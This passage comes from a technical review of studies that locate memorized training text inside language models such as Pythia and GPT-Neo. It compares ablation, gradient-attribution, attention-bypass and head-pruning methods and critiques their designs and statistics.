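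The methods did less well at preserving the model's performance on other text. Hard Concrete raised the 6.9B model's perplexity on random passages by about a tenth, from 5.24. Other memorized sequences lost 14.7 points of accuracy, or about 7 tokens out of 48. When Hard Concrete switched off only 0.1 percent of the neurons, the target sequence lost 29.2 points and the other memorized sequences lost 3.8.

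Even a loss of 3.8 points could be serious for text that the model is supposed to keep reciting. At 96 percent accuracy, about two tokens in 48 are wrong, and one is enough to break an exact copy. If the errors fell at random across all the other sequences, the model would still recite only about one in seven exactly. The errors probably fall mainly on a few sequences, leaving most of the others intact, but an average can't show this. A count of the sequences the model still reproduced exactly would have been more informative.

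Chang and colleagues write that Integrated Gradients preserves other text best, but it also removes less of the target, so it is fairer to compare the methods when they remove about the same amount. In the 2.8B model, Hard Concrete at 0.1 percent of neurons removed 29.0 points of the target, and the other sequences lost 3.7 points. Integrated Gradients at 0.5 percent removed 30.3 points of the target, and the other sequences lost 2.1. Integrated Gradients was therefore more selective in this model, though it needed five times as many neurons. In the 6.9B model, the two methods were about equally selective. The target lost 29.2 points with Hard Concrete and 32.3 with Integrated Gradients, while the other sequences lost 3.8 and 4.9.

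The two mask methods do best on Pythia in both benchmarks. Activations removed less of the memorized text than Integrated Gradients, but found more of the altered neurons whenever the researchers had altered 0.1 percent of neurons. Chang and colleagues' claim that both benchmarks rank the five methods in the same order, with Activations last, is therefore only partly true for Pythia.

They also tested whether a memorized text depends on a single layer, using GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers. Switching off a fixed number of neurons spread over 47 layers removed much more of the target text than switching off the same number in one layer. The lowest layer was an exception, but switching off neurons there also badly damaged other memorized text. This is good evidence that memorized text isn't stored in a single layer's MLP, at least in that model.

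### Why the neurons aren't specific to one text

This is partly because all five methods score a neuron by how much it matters for the target text, without lowering the score if it also matters for other texts. A neuron that helps the model recite any sequence, perhaps by handling line breaks or by making the model more confident in a likely next word, can therefore score highly for hundreds of sequences. Maini and colleagues avoided this in their image classifiers by searching for neurons that mattered for one image and had little effect on a random batch of others.

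The model may also use the same neurons for related texts. Chang and colleagues studied this using 105 sequences that GPT-2 XL had memorized, which they sorted by hand into categories. When they switched off the neurons that Hard Concrete had found for one postal address, the model also made many errors on other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another in the same way. The researchers found web pages that quote several of these works together, so the model may have learned them partly from the same documents. They didn't sort the Pythia sequences into categories, so it is unclear whether the errors in Pythia follow the same pattern.

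Some sharing is unavoidable, as a simple count shows. If each text needed 0.1 percent of the neurons in every layer for itself alone, a model would have room for

$$\frac{1}{0.001} = 1{,}000$$

texts. In a sample of just 0.07 percent of the training sequences, Chang and colleagues found more than 500 different texts that the 6.9B model had memorized. The model must have memorized far more than 1,000 texts, so most of them have to share neurons, unless a typical text needs far fewer than the methods named.

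A text could still depend on a unique combination of neurons, as a word is a unique combination of letters. Deleting one word's letters from the alphabet would damage many other words. If memorized text works like this, even a perfect method that switches off whole neurons could not remove one text without damaging others. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the problem lies in the methods or the models.

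Their experiments covered only the MLPs. They also set the neurons to zero, which can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Replacing each neuron's activity with its average would be a gentler test, which they mention but did not try.

### Gradients and changed prompts in GPT-Neo 125M

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, by Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), searched the attention heads as well. The researchers studied GPT-Neo 125M, which was trained on the Pile but is not a Pythia model. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They called a paragraph of 100 tokens memorized if the model reproduced the last 50 exactly from the first 50. Of 13,450 paragraphs, 442 met this definition. For comparison, they used 12,422 paragraphs on which the model got no more than the first 10 tokens right.

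To find which parts of the prompt matter, they first replaced one token with a random one, generated the continuation again, and repeated this for each of the 50 positions. A single change sometimes destroyed the recitation. In a newsletter sign-up text, replacing the word "email" reduced the number of correct tokens by 45, even though it was about 20 tokens before the continuation began. The model usually went on with different text that still made sense. On average, though, memorized continuations were harder to disrupt than the model's continuations of other paragraphs.

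To find the weights involved, Stoehr and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss on the continuation for each weight. They scored every component, such as one of the matrices of an attention head, by the largest absolute gradient among its weights. The gradients for memorized paragraphs were smaller overall, as one would expect when the loss is already low, but they were relatively larger in the lower layers. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction for the lower layers. The main text, the conclusion and a caption in the appendix all agree that the gradients there are larger.)

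Gradients show where a small change in a weight would affect the loss most, which isn't necessarily where the model stores the text. The researchers therefore tested the weights by changing them. They fine-tuned the model to make this quantity small:

$$-L(\text{memorized paragraph}) + D(\text{current}, \text{original})$$

The first term rewards a high loss on the memorized paragraph. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Here it compares the model's current predictions on ordinary paragraphs with its original ones, so it penalizes damage to other text. Stoehr and colleagues took ten training steps and changed either all the weights, a random 0.1 percent, or the 0.1 percent with the largest gradients. Changing the weights with the largest gradients removed the most memorized text and changed the other continuations least.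 Changing random weights did not achieve the goal at all.

At first sight, these results meet all three conditions for a localization. But the comparison with random weights favours the chosen ones by design. Adam's first step moves every weight by the full learning rate $\eta$, so the loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx \eta \sum_i |g_i|$$

where the sum runs over the weights that are free to move and $g_i$ is the gradient of each. Selecting the largest gradients makes this sum as large as possible, so these weights should beat random ones wherever the model stores the text. The penalty for damage plays no part in the selection either. Before the first step, the current and original predictions are identical, so the gradient of $D$ is zero. Chang and colleagues prefer ablation for a related reason. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in many ways, and it can succeed even if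 the researchers have picked the wrong location.

Attention head 2 in layer 1 (counting both from zero) had the largest gradient score. When the model predicts the first token of the continuation, this head attends mostly to rare words in the prompt, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe", and less to punctuation and common words. The correlation between the attention it gives a token and the token's frequency rank within the paragraph was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine the rare words of a prompt into a signature and use it to look up the paragraph.

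This idea fits the finding that a single distinctive word can break a recitation, but the researchers never switched the head off, so they did not test whether recitation depends on it. They also calculated the correlation over all the paragraphs, not just the memorized ones. The head therefore seems to pick out rare words in any text, and ordinary predictions may depend on it too. In another experiment, they copied internal states between runs with the original and changed prompts, and the results pointed to other components. The head is a good candidate for an ablation test in GPT-Neo and, if a similar head exists there, in Pythia.

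### Bypassing attention in Pythia

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, intervened in the attention of four Pythia models, from 1.4B to 12B, and two larger GPT-Neo models. Setting the output of a whole attention layer to zero can make a model write gibberish, so they used a milder intervention. An attention head normally gives each position a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones:

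$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} \, u_j$$

Here $u_j$ is the information from position $j$, and $a_{tj}$ is its weight in the output at position $t$. The bypass sets the weight of the current position to 1 and all others to 0, so the output is $u_t$. The layer still outputs the usual kind of information, but takes none from earlier positions.

For Pythia, the researchers used about 15,000 sequences, almost all of which had been memorized by models of all four sizes, with the usual 32-token prompts and continuations. They bypassed the attention in one layer at a time and compared the loss of memorization with the change in scores on five benchmarks of general ability. Bypassing an early layer often ruined both. Bypassing a later layer, especially one in the last quarter, reduced memorization and hardly changed the benchmark scores. Bypassing a single layer had less effect in the larger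 models. Bypassing any quarter of the layers at once reduced exact recitation to almost zero, and bypassing the last quarter lowered the benchmark scores the least.

The model needed attention in all four quarters of its layers to recite its text, so the results don't support Menta and colleagues' conclusion that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorization. The last quarter differs from the others in that benchmark scores depend on it less. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, in which a model can keep its score as long as the right answer stays slightly more probable than the wrong ones, whereas exact recitation is much easier to disrupt. A fairer comparison would measure how often the bypass changes the model's greedy continuation of ordinary text, as Stoehr and colleagues did.

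The benchmark results suggest that the later layers do more than reproduce memorized text. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, the model whose results the paper describes in most detail, the bypass lowered scores more on tests of language understanding than on tests of reasoning. In one of the language tests, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which often depends on much earlier text.

The paper also derives an upper limit on how much a bypass can change a layer's output, and shows that later layers can amplify a change made in an earlier one. This helps explain why bypassing early layers is so destructive. But the argument isn't specific to memorized text, and the actual change may be smaller than the limit. The derivation also assumes that each MLP works on the output of the attention in the same layer, while in Pythia the two run in parallel.

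### Removing attention heads

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed individual heads from the deduplicated 2.8B and 6.9B models, and from GPT-2 XL. They gave every head a switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on a collection of Wikipedia articles or, in a second version, on text from LAMBADA. They did not search for heads that matter for memorized text. They then tested the pruned models on 20,000 sequences from EleutherAI's lists of memorized text, and compared them with models that had lost the same number of randomly chosen heads, averaging over five selections.

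| Model | Heads removed, out of 1,024 | Chosen with | Still memorized: chosen heads removed | Still memorized: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 396 | Wikipedia | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| 2.8B | 249 | LAMBADA | 6,995 | 7,326 |
| 6.9B | 374 | Wikipedia | 3,500 | 4,751 |
| 6.9B | 244 | LAMBADA | 7,222 | 7,503 |

Removing random heads reduced memorization almost as much as removing the chosen ones, but it hurt the rest of the model's performance. Removing the chosen heads slightly improved the 2.8B model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 7.56 to 7.32, while removing random heads raised it to 18.30.

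This method locates memorization no better than chance, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is spread across the attention heads. More interestingly, a model can lose more than a third of its heads and still predict Wikipedia articles as well as before, yet fail to reproduce most of the text it had memorized. But the paper reports each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to choose the heads. The switches may have specialized the model in one kind of text, and much of what Pythia memorized is code. Measuring perplexity on code the model had not memorized would show whether it had lost particular files or its general ability to write code.

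The paper gives the count before pruning as exactly 20,000 whether the prompt and continuation were 16, 32 or 50 tokens long. EleutherAI's lists only show that the model reproduces a sequence at 32 tokens, and Eichin and colleagues could not confirm even that for 10 to 20 percent of the sequences they sampled. Unless the researchers selected sequences that the model reproduced at every length, the true starting counts were probably lower and the falls after pruning somewhat smaller. For GPT-2 XL, the paper also prints the same three counts for two random selections that removed different numbers of heads, which looks like a copying error.

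Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also measured how far the model's first choice of token was ahead of its second. They used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the 2.8B model, the average gap was 8.79 on memorized text and 2.01 on other text. If $\Delta$ is the gap between two logits, the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{\Delta}$, so these gaps correspond to ratios of

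$$e^{8.79} \approx 6{,}600 \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{2.01} \approx 7.5$$

This would explain why memorized continuations in GPT-Neo survived changes to the prompt better than others. After pruning with Wikipedia text, the gap fell to 3.60 on memorized text and 1.86 on other text.

In the unpruned model, heads also put more than 95 percent of their attention on a single position 1.4 times as often for memorized text as for other text. Pruning narrowed this difference. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that the model's high confidence comes from many heads attending to the same position. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and that they did not compare memorized text with unmemorized text that is equally easy to predict. The pattern could therefore occur in predictable text generally.

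### Reading memorization from attention patterns

Another approach is to train a separate classifier, or probe, to recognize memorized text from a model's internal states. Dentan and colleagues came closest to this for Pythia by training image-recognition networks on attention weights. When the networks had to distinguish between unmemorized text, recitation, reconstruction and recollection, their lowest F1 score was 64.4 percent for the 6.9B model alone, almost the same as for the 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B models together. The best division into four classes listed for the 6.9B model reached 71.5 percent.

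These scores show that attention patterns contain information about the kind of text, but not that the model uses those patterns to recite it. For instance, a probe could recognize a licence notice from its layout. To show that recitation depends on the heads a probe uses, researchers would have to switch off those heads and check whether the model stops reciting.

### Comparing the answers

The studies differ in so many ways that their answers are hard to compare directly.

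| Study | Model | Kind of text | Parts searched | Test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Image classifiers | Mislabeled images | Neurons, layers | Remove neurons until the answer changes | A few neurons in several layers |
| Chang and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, GPT-2 | One memorized sequence at a time | MLP neurons | Switch off 0.1% or 0.5% | Neurons in many layers, partly shared with other text |
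| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | 442 varied paragraphs | Attention and MLP weights | Gradients, fine-tuning of 0.1% of weights | Lower layers, with one prominent head |
| Menta and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B to 12B, GPT-Neo | Sequences memorized at every size | Attention layers | Bypass one layer or a quarter of them | Later layers, judged by harm to benchmarks |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, GPT-2 XL | 20,000 listed sequences | Attention heads | Remove 24% to 39% (Pythia) | No particular group of heads |
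| Dentan and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B | Memorized and unmemorized text | Attention weights | Train a classifier | Patterns differ by kind of text |

The studies disagree most clearly about which layers matter most for memorization. Stoehr and colleagues point to the lower layers, as do Eichin and colleagues, who used training gradients in Pythia. Menta and colleagues point to the later ones. Differences in what they measured can explain most of this disagreement. If a lower layer is essential for both memorized text and everything else, it will have large gradients, but it will look like a bad place to intervene because benchmark scores collapse. Menta and colleagues in effect looked for layers that matter more for recitation than for their benchmarks. In their experiments, bypassing the lowest quarter of the layers also stopped recitation, so their results are compatible with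 an important role for the lower layers.

The results also appear to conflict on how many parts must be switched off, but the two studies chose those parts differently. Chang and colleagues disrupted a text by switching off a few hundred of half a million neurons, choosing a new set for every sequence. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed hundreds of about a thousand heads, and some sequences still survived, but they used a single set of heads for all 20,000 sequences, without targeting any particular one. The two studies also looked at different parts of the model. Nobody in these studies searched for the smallest set of heads whose removal would stop Pythia from reproducing a given sequence.

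The small number of neurons is also compatible with the finding by Huang and colleagues that recitation draws on general language ability. Ablation finds the parts whose removal stops recitation, and these may be only a small fraction of the parts the model uses to recite.

Differences in design can't settle whether related texts share neurons in Pythia or the methods fail to separate them. Researchers could test this by adding a penalty to the Hard Concrete masks for damaging other memorized text, then repeating the deletions on the same 500 sequences. If the model still failed to reproduce the target but the damage to other text disappeared, the original scoring would have been the problem. If the damage remained, shared neurons would be the more likely explanation, and permanently removing a single text by switching off whole neurons would also damage other memorized text.

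## Tracing memorization through gradient updates

Ablation can show which parts of a finished model a memorized text depends on, but not how the model came to memorize it or why some texts stay memorized while others are forgotten. To study these questions, Eichin and colleagues analyzed the training updates. They calculated how much a training step would raise or lower the model's loss on a given text, and which training data and layers were responsible for the change. They also used these measurements to predict memorization early in training and to choose weights to switch off.

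### Splitting a change in loss into its causes

A training step moves all the weights, so it changes the model's loss on every text, including those outside the batch. For a very small step, the change in the loss on a sequence $x$ is

$$\Delta \ell(x) \approx \nabla \ell(x) \cdot (w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\nabla \ell(x)$ is the list of gradients for all the weights. The dot means multiplying each gradient by the change in its weight and adding the results.

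The formula is only approximate, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Replacing the gradient with $\Phi(x)$, its average along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, makes the formula exact. Eichin and colleagues calculated this average from 100 points on the line, using a method from the earlier paper *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's tests on three small networks, 100 points were enough to reproduce every decision the networks made. With 10 points, the match for a small transformer was only 75 percent.

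The movement of the weights is also a sum. One part comes from each sequence in the batch and another from the running average of earlier gradients. A third comes from weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If $u_k$ is the part from source $k$, which the optimizer subtracts from the weights, then

$$\Delta \ell(x) = -\sum_k \Phi(x) \cdot u_k = -\sum_k \lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \, \lVert u_k \rVert \, \cos(\Phi(x), u_k)$$

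The sensitivity, $\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert$, is how strongly the loss on $x$ responds to changes in the weights. The update size, $\lVert u_k \rVert$, is how far source $k$ moves the weights. The alignment is the cosine, which is 1 if the source moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on $x$ fastest and −1 if it moves them in the opposite direction. If the alignment is 0, even a large update leaves the loss on $x$ unchanged.

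A model could train on a text and still get worse at it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the sensitivity is 2 and one copy of the text in the batch produces an update of size 0.01 with an alignment of 0.35. The rest of the batch produces an update of size 0.1 with an alignment of −0.05.

$$\text{the copy:} \quad -2 \times 0.01 \times 0.35 = -0.007$$

$$\text{other data:} \quad -2 \times 0.1 \times (-0.05) = +0.01$$

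The loss on the text rises by 0.003 overall. With two copies in the batch, it would fall by 0.004. If the other data had an alignment of 0, a single copy would lower the loss by 0.007, and later batches would not raise it again.

Eichin and colleagues use this difference to explain why recited text needs repetition and recollected text does not. On their account, other training data keep overwriting what the model has learned of a recited text, so it needs new copies to restore it. Other data mostly leave recollected text alone. (Real overwriting must be much slower than in the example. A text with 100 copies appears about once every 1,000 steps, so a single step can undo only a tiny part of what each copy adds.)

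### The sample and the approximations

The study covers six models trained on deduplicated data, from 160M to 6.9B parameters, and concentrates on the 1B model. For each model, Eichin and colleagues chose 128 sequences of 64 tokens, 32 in each of four groups.

| Group | Copies of the continuation | Memorized by the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than 5 | Yes |
| Recollected | Up to 5 | Yes |
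| Duplicated controls | More than 5 | No |
| Other controls | Up to 5 | No |

(The paper's appendix lists the duplicated controls as having five copies or fewer. This is probably a typing error, since it would make the two control groups identical.)

The memorized sequences come from EleutherAI's lists, including the 160M list that Prashanth and colleagues left out. Between 10 and 20 percent of these sequences failed a repeat of the 32-token test. The 2.8B model probably trained on the standard Pile, so copy counts from the deduplicated Pile may be too low for it, and some of its "recollected" sequences may be recitations.

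At each of 33 checkpoints, the researchers simulated one training step rather than reconstructing Pythia's real ones. They used a batch of 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, with the sampled sequences added. This measures the effect a copy of a text would have at that point in training, whether or not the model trained on it then. The technique comes from *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026), which added translated text to simulated batches to study how a multilingual model learns to translate words.

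Eichin and colleagues say that only the last checkpoint had trained on the batch. This can't be right for the deduplicated models, which repeated nearly half their data, so the later checkpoints had already trained on the same documents. The effect on the results is probably small, because training once on ordinary text changes a model very little.

Leaving out the running average of gradients could matter more. At Pythia's settings, the current batch supplies only a tenth of each step, and earlier batches supply the rest. The researchers set the contribution from earlier batches to zero because they did not have the optimizer state. Eichin, Du and colleagues measured the effect of this running average in EuroLLM, another language model, and found that it switched between raising and lowering the loss from one checkpoint to the next. The omitted contribution may therefore behave differently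 from the current batch's.

Adam also divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Eichin and colleagues estimated this average from 256 other sequences:

$$\hat{v} \approx \mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{1{,}024}$$

For a given weight, $\mu$ is the average gradient and $\sigma^2$ is the gradient's variance between sequences. The divisor 1,024 is Pythia's batch size, and averaging over a batch that large cancels most of the random variation. The researchers calculate that, if the variation is normally distributed, the resulting updates should be off by about 4 percent.

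They also support the estimate by noting that the simulated steps consistently lowered the loss on the sampled text. This is weak evidence, because dividing a sequence's gradient by any set of positive numbers gives an update that lowers the loss on that sequence, as long as the step is small. A better check would be to repeat the analysis with and without the approximations on the 1B model whose optimizer state EleutherAI has released (the standard version, judging by its name).

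The formula is therefore exact for the simulated steps, not for Pythia's real training. It also doesn't show what would have happened without a given sequence. Eichin, Du and colleagues write that their framework is not designed to provide causal explanations. In their tests on small image classifiers, its scores predicted the effect of removing training data no better than existing methods did.

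### Self-alignment and overwriting

In the 1B model, recited text had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with the update from its own copy for most of training. Recollected text averaged about 0.25 and the controls about 0.18. Eichin and colleagues conclude that this self-alignment enables memorization.

It is not obvious why self-alignment should be below 1 at all, since the update from a copy comes from the text's own gradient. With the simplest training rule and a small step, it would be 1. Most of the difference probably comes from Adam's division. Suppose that a model has two weights, a text has a gradient of 1 for both, and recent gradients were typically 1 for one weight and 10 for the other. Adam then moves the weights in proportion to 1 and 0.1, and the self-alignment is

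$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \, \sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.77$$

High self-alignment therefore means that Adam's rescaling changes the direction of the text's gradient only slightly. The memorized groups already had higher self-alignment at the start of training, before the model could have memorized anything, so at least part of the difference must come from the kind of text in each group.

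The effect of training on other data differed more clearly between the two kinds of memorized text. Until step 128, this training helped with recited text. From step 256, its alignment with recited text was negative and kept falling until the end of training. For recollected text and the controls, the alignment stayed close to zero for most of training. Weight decay also worked against recited text throughout, while its effect on recollected text in the lower layers faded in the second half of training.

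Another result is consistent with overwriting. Recited text had the highest sensitivity of the four groups but the smallest updates, although both come from the same gradient. Adam makes smaller changes to weights that usually have large gradients, so recited text seems to rely on weights for which other text also produces large gradients. Overwriting is most likely in those weights.

However, the negative alignment could be a result of repetition rather than the reason the model needs it. Suppose a text has thousands of copies and the model's loss on it has stopped changing. Each new copy still lowers the loss a little, so everything else must on average raise it by the same amount. Any heavily repeated text would then show a negative alignment with other data, whether or not the model needed all those copies to memorize it.

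The comparison also has a selection problem. The recollected sequences are ones that the final model had memorized after only a few exposures, so the group excludes any rare text that other data had overwritten. We would therefore expect other data to do little harm to the rare texts that survived, and this doesn't explain why they survived. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring the alignment of many rare sequences soon after the model trains on them, then checking whether alignment predicts which ones stay memorized.

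Some recollected text, such as Bible passages, may also be repeated more often than its copy count suggests, because it exists in many slightly different versions. Training on one version could repair the model's memory of another, which would make the harm from unrelated data harder to see.

Other studies also find that later training erodes memorized text. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports a strong recency bias in OLMo-2 13B and more memorization of repeated text. In *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, Leybzon and Kervadec found that models sometimes forget an example and memorize it again later, and that examples memorized early are more likely to last. The formula also fits Lesci and colleagues' learning-rate explanation for recency, because a lower learning rate shrinks both the gain from a new copy and the harm from other data, even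 if the alignments stay the same.

Eichin and colleagues also found that overwriting in the lower layers was weaker in larger models, and that weight decay even helped memorization slightly in the largest ones. This could explain why larger models forget less, as Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) found in *Memorization Without Overfitting*.

The two studies disagree about whether larger models also memorize faster, as Tirumala and colleagues reported. The Pythia results are weak evidence because Eichin and colleagues drew each model's sample from that model's own list of memorized sequences. A larger model's list includes text that smaller models never memorized, and such text may take longer to learn. A fair comparison would use the same sequences for every model size.

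### When memorized text separates from the controls

In the 1B model, the average loss was visibly lower on recited text than on the controls by step 256. The same was true of recollected text by step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training. Eichin and colleagues conclude that a large part of memorization happens very early.

For recollected text, most of this early difference can't come from training on the sequences themselves. The deduplicated models took about 98,700 steps to go through their data once. The chance that a text with a single copy had appeared by step 1,000 was therefore

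$$\frac{1{,}000}{98{,}700} \approx 1\%$$

Even for a text with five copies, it was only about 5 percent. The model was already better at predicting most of these sequences before it had trained on them, so they must have been easier to predict than the controls, or similar to other text the model had trained on. The early difference for recited text is more likely to involve memorization, since a text with 1,000 copies would have appeared two or three times by step 256.

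The researchers describe three phases of memorization, with transitions near steps 5,000 and 20,000. They argue that most of the mechanisms form early, and that later training mainly refines and maintains existing memories. They also compared the timing with BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The model's BLiMP score levelled off at around the same time as its loss on the sampled text, which the paper puts at about step 10,000 in one place and about step 5,000 in another. They see the similar timing as evidence that memorization and basic language ability develop together.

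At step 20,000, the model had yet to train on about 80 percent of the texts that appear only once in its data, so it can't have been maintaining memories of them. The Poisson result for the 12B models also suggests that many memories form later, although a general mechanism for reciting text may well form by step 20,000. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite evidence that models memorize most readily between 10 and 20 percent of the way through training, or roughly steps 14,000 to 29,000 in Pythia. They suggest that earlier checkpoints may lack the language ability to store exact wording.

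### Predicting memorization at step 10,000

If memorized text differs from other text this early, the measurements should help predict which sequences the final model will memorize. Eichin and colleagues tested this with a simple linear classifier. Its inputs were the loss (which the paper calls cross-entropy) and five measurements from the decomposition: sensitivity, the size of the text's own update, and the text's alignment with that update, with other training data and with weight decay. The researchers divided the 128 sequences into six parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other five.

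The table gives the results from the checkpoint at step 10,000, with the number of correct predictions in brackets.

| Inputs | 1B model | 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient measurements | 90.6% (116) | 88.3% (113) |
| Loss only | 84.4% (108) | 77.3% (99) |
| Gradient measurements only | 75.0% (96) | – |

For the 1B model, accuracy with all the inputs peaked at 96.1 percent at step 40,000, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the 6.9B model, the loss alone didn't match the accuracy of all the inputs until the final checkpoint. The researchers suggest that larger models predict ordinary text so well that a low loss is a weaker sign of memorization.

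In the 1B model, adding the gradient measurements increased the number of correctly classified sequences by only eight. Whether this could be chance depends on how the predictions with and without those measurements overlap, which the paper doesn't report. Eight corrected errors and no new ones would be convincing evidence of an improvement ($p \approx 0.008$), but 14 corrected errors and six new ones would be much weaker evidence ($p \approx 0.12$). The gain of 14 sequences in the 6.9B model makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

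The classifier also gives limited support to the self-alignment explanation. When it used only gradient measurements, self-alignment was the strongest sign of memorization at almost every checkpoint. When it could also use the loss, self-alignment added little. Sensitivity was then the most useful gradient measurement early in training, and alignment with other data and with weight decay also contributed.

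Some of the accuracy may come from differences in style between the groups. At step 256, when the model had trained on only 0.2 percent of its data, the classifier was already right 67 to 69 percent of the time with every combination of inputs. Prashanth and colleagues found that memorized prose includes a lot of legal and religious text, which a classifier might recognize from its vocabulary alone. Researchers could check this by training a classifier on only the words, without Pythia, as they do to test membership inference attacks.

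An accuracy of 90.6 percent sounds much better than the 2023 forecasts from early checkpoints, which caught only half of the sequences that the 12B model went on to memorize. The two results aren't comparable, because half of this sample was memorized. In the full training data, memorized sequences are rare. Suppose that the classifier were right about 90.6 percent of memorized sequences and the same share of unmemorized ones, and that 1.62 percent of all sequences were memorized, the rate that Biderman and colleagues found for the standard 12B model. The share of its warnings that were correct would be

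$$\frac{0.906 \times 0.0162}{0.906 \times 0.0162 + 0.094 \times 0.9838} \approx 14\%$$

At the deduplicated 1B model's own rate of 0.71 percent, it would be about 6 percent. The first checkpoint in the 2023 study had a precision of 92 percent.

A forecast with many false alarms could still be useful to the engineer in that study, who cared mainly about not missing anything. If the engineer had 1,000 sensitive sequences and the final model was going to memorize 16 of them, this classifier would flag about 107 sequences and miss only one or two of the 16. That would be an improvement only if the accuracy held up on a representative sample that included code. The test used a model 7 percent of the way through training to predict what the same model would memorize by the end, so it doesn't show that a small model could predict memorization in a large one.

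The full measurements take too much computation to run on a whole training set, so Eichin and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to approximate them using the gradients that training already produces.

### Lower layers and MLPs

The effect of an update is a sum over all the weights, so researchers can divide it between layers and component types. In the 1B model, Eichin and colleagues found that the loss on memorized text was most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where self-alignment was also highest. The overwriting of recited text was also concentrated in the lowest layers (0 to 3 of 16), especially late in training.

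The MLPs contributed more to the self-alignment of memorized text than any other type of component. However, an MLP in Pythia has twice as many weights as the attention heads in the same layer, which tends to increase its total contribution. Comparing memorized text with the controls is more informative, because both groups use the same model. The MLPs' contribution was about twice as large for memorized text as for the controls. The attention weights that determine what information to move also contributed much more for memorized text.

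A large change during training isn't enough to show that a weight stores memorized text. Training changed the input embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers at the start of the network, more than any other part of the model, so most of the highest-scoring weights were there. But switching off those weights made the model worse at ordinary text at the same rate as it lost its memorized text. The researchers concluded that the scores for the embeddings were a side effect of training, and excluded embeddings from their main ablations.

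### Switching off the highest-scoring weights

To choose which weights to ablate, Eichin and colleagues added up how much each weight had helped to lower the loss on the 64 memorized sequences across all checkpoints. They then set the highest-scoring weights in the final model to zero and counted how many of the 64 sequences it could still reproduce.

In the 1B model, scores from the first 2,000 steps were enough to stop almost all the recitation by switching off 0.02 percent of the eligible weights. With scores from later in training, 0.002 percent was enough. Each layer of this model has about $12 \times 2{,}048^2$ weights in its attention heads and MLP, so this is a very small number:

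$$0.00002 \times 16 \times 12 \times 2{,}048^2 \approx 16{,}000$$

The smaller ablations raised the loss on the control text by less than 0.1, which is an increase in perplexity of up to about 10 percent. The other models up to 2.8B had a similar range in which an ablation stopped recitation without much effect on the control loss. Replacing the weights with an average value worked about as well as setting them to zero.

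Most of the removed weights were in the attention layers, even though the MLPs contributed most to self-alignment. This is possible if the MLP contribution is spread thinly over many weights while a few attention weights have large individual effects.

This led the researchers to try switching off whole attention heads. Updates from recited texts were strongly aligned with one another, and until about step 20,000 this alignment came largely from attention in the lower layers. The researchers therefore switched off heads one at a time in the three attention layers where the alignment was greatest. Most heads made little difference, but without head 0 in layer 0, the 1B model could reproduce only five recited sequences and one recollected sequence.

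Eichin and colleagues compare this to the prominent attention head in GPT-Neo 125M, although nobody switched that head off in the GPT-Neo study. In Pythia, switching the head off raised the loss on control text by about 0.25, which multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$. That 28 percent increase is substantial damage. The model probably needs the head for most text, and exact recitation may just be the first thing to fail.

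A single head was also enough to stop most recitation in the smaller models, but not in any model from 1.4B upwards. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, so the number of heads can't explain this difference. Larger models may have several heads that do the same job, which would fit Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's finding that removing different sets of heads from the 2.8B and 6.9B models reduced memorization. But the search covered only three layers and didn't include pairs of heads, so it could have missed an important head in another layer or two heads that can each replace the other.

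Loss on control text is also a poor measure of how selective an ablation is, because a single wrong token makes a memorized sequence fail the 32-token test. A fairer comparison would count how many tokens change in memorized and control text. The researchers measured the share of tokens that changed in the control continuations, but their discussion relies on the loss. They also describe a baseline that switches off the same number of random weights, but they don't discuss its results. The ablations may still be more selective than random damage, since the 2.8B model's high confidence on memorized text should make its recitation harder to disrupt.

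The most important limitation is that the researchers chose the weights and tested the ablation on the same 64 sequences. The result shows that these sequences depend on a small set of weights, but other memorized text might depend on different ones. To find out, researchers could choose the weights using half of the sequences and test the ablation on the other half. If the model also failed to reproduce the second half, the weights would probably be part of a general mechanism for recitation. If it still reproduced the second half, the weights would be more specific to the texts used to choose them, and switching them off would be a more promising way to remove only those texts.

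## Removing memorized sequences and testing whether they are gone

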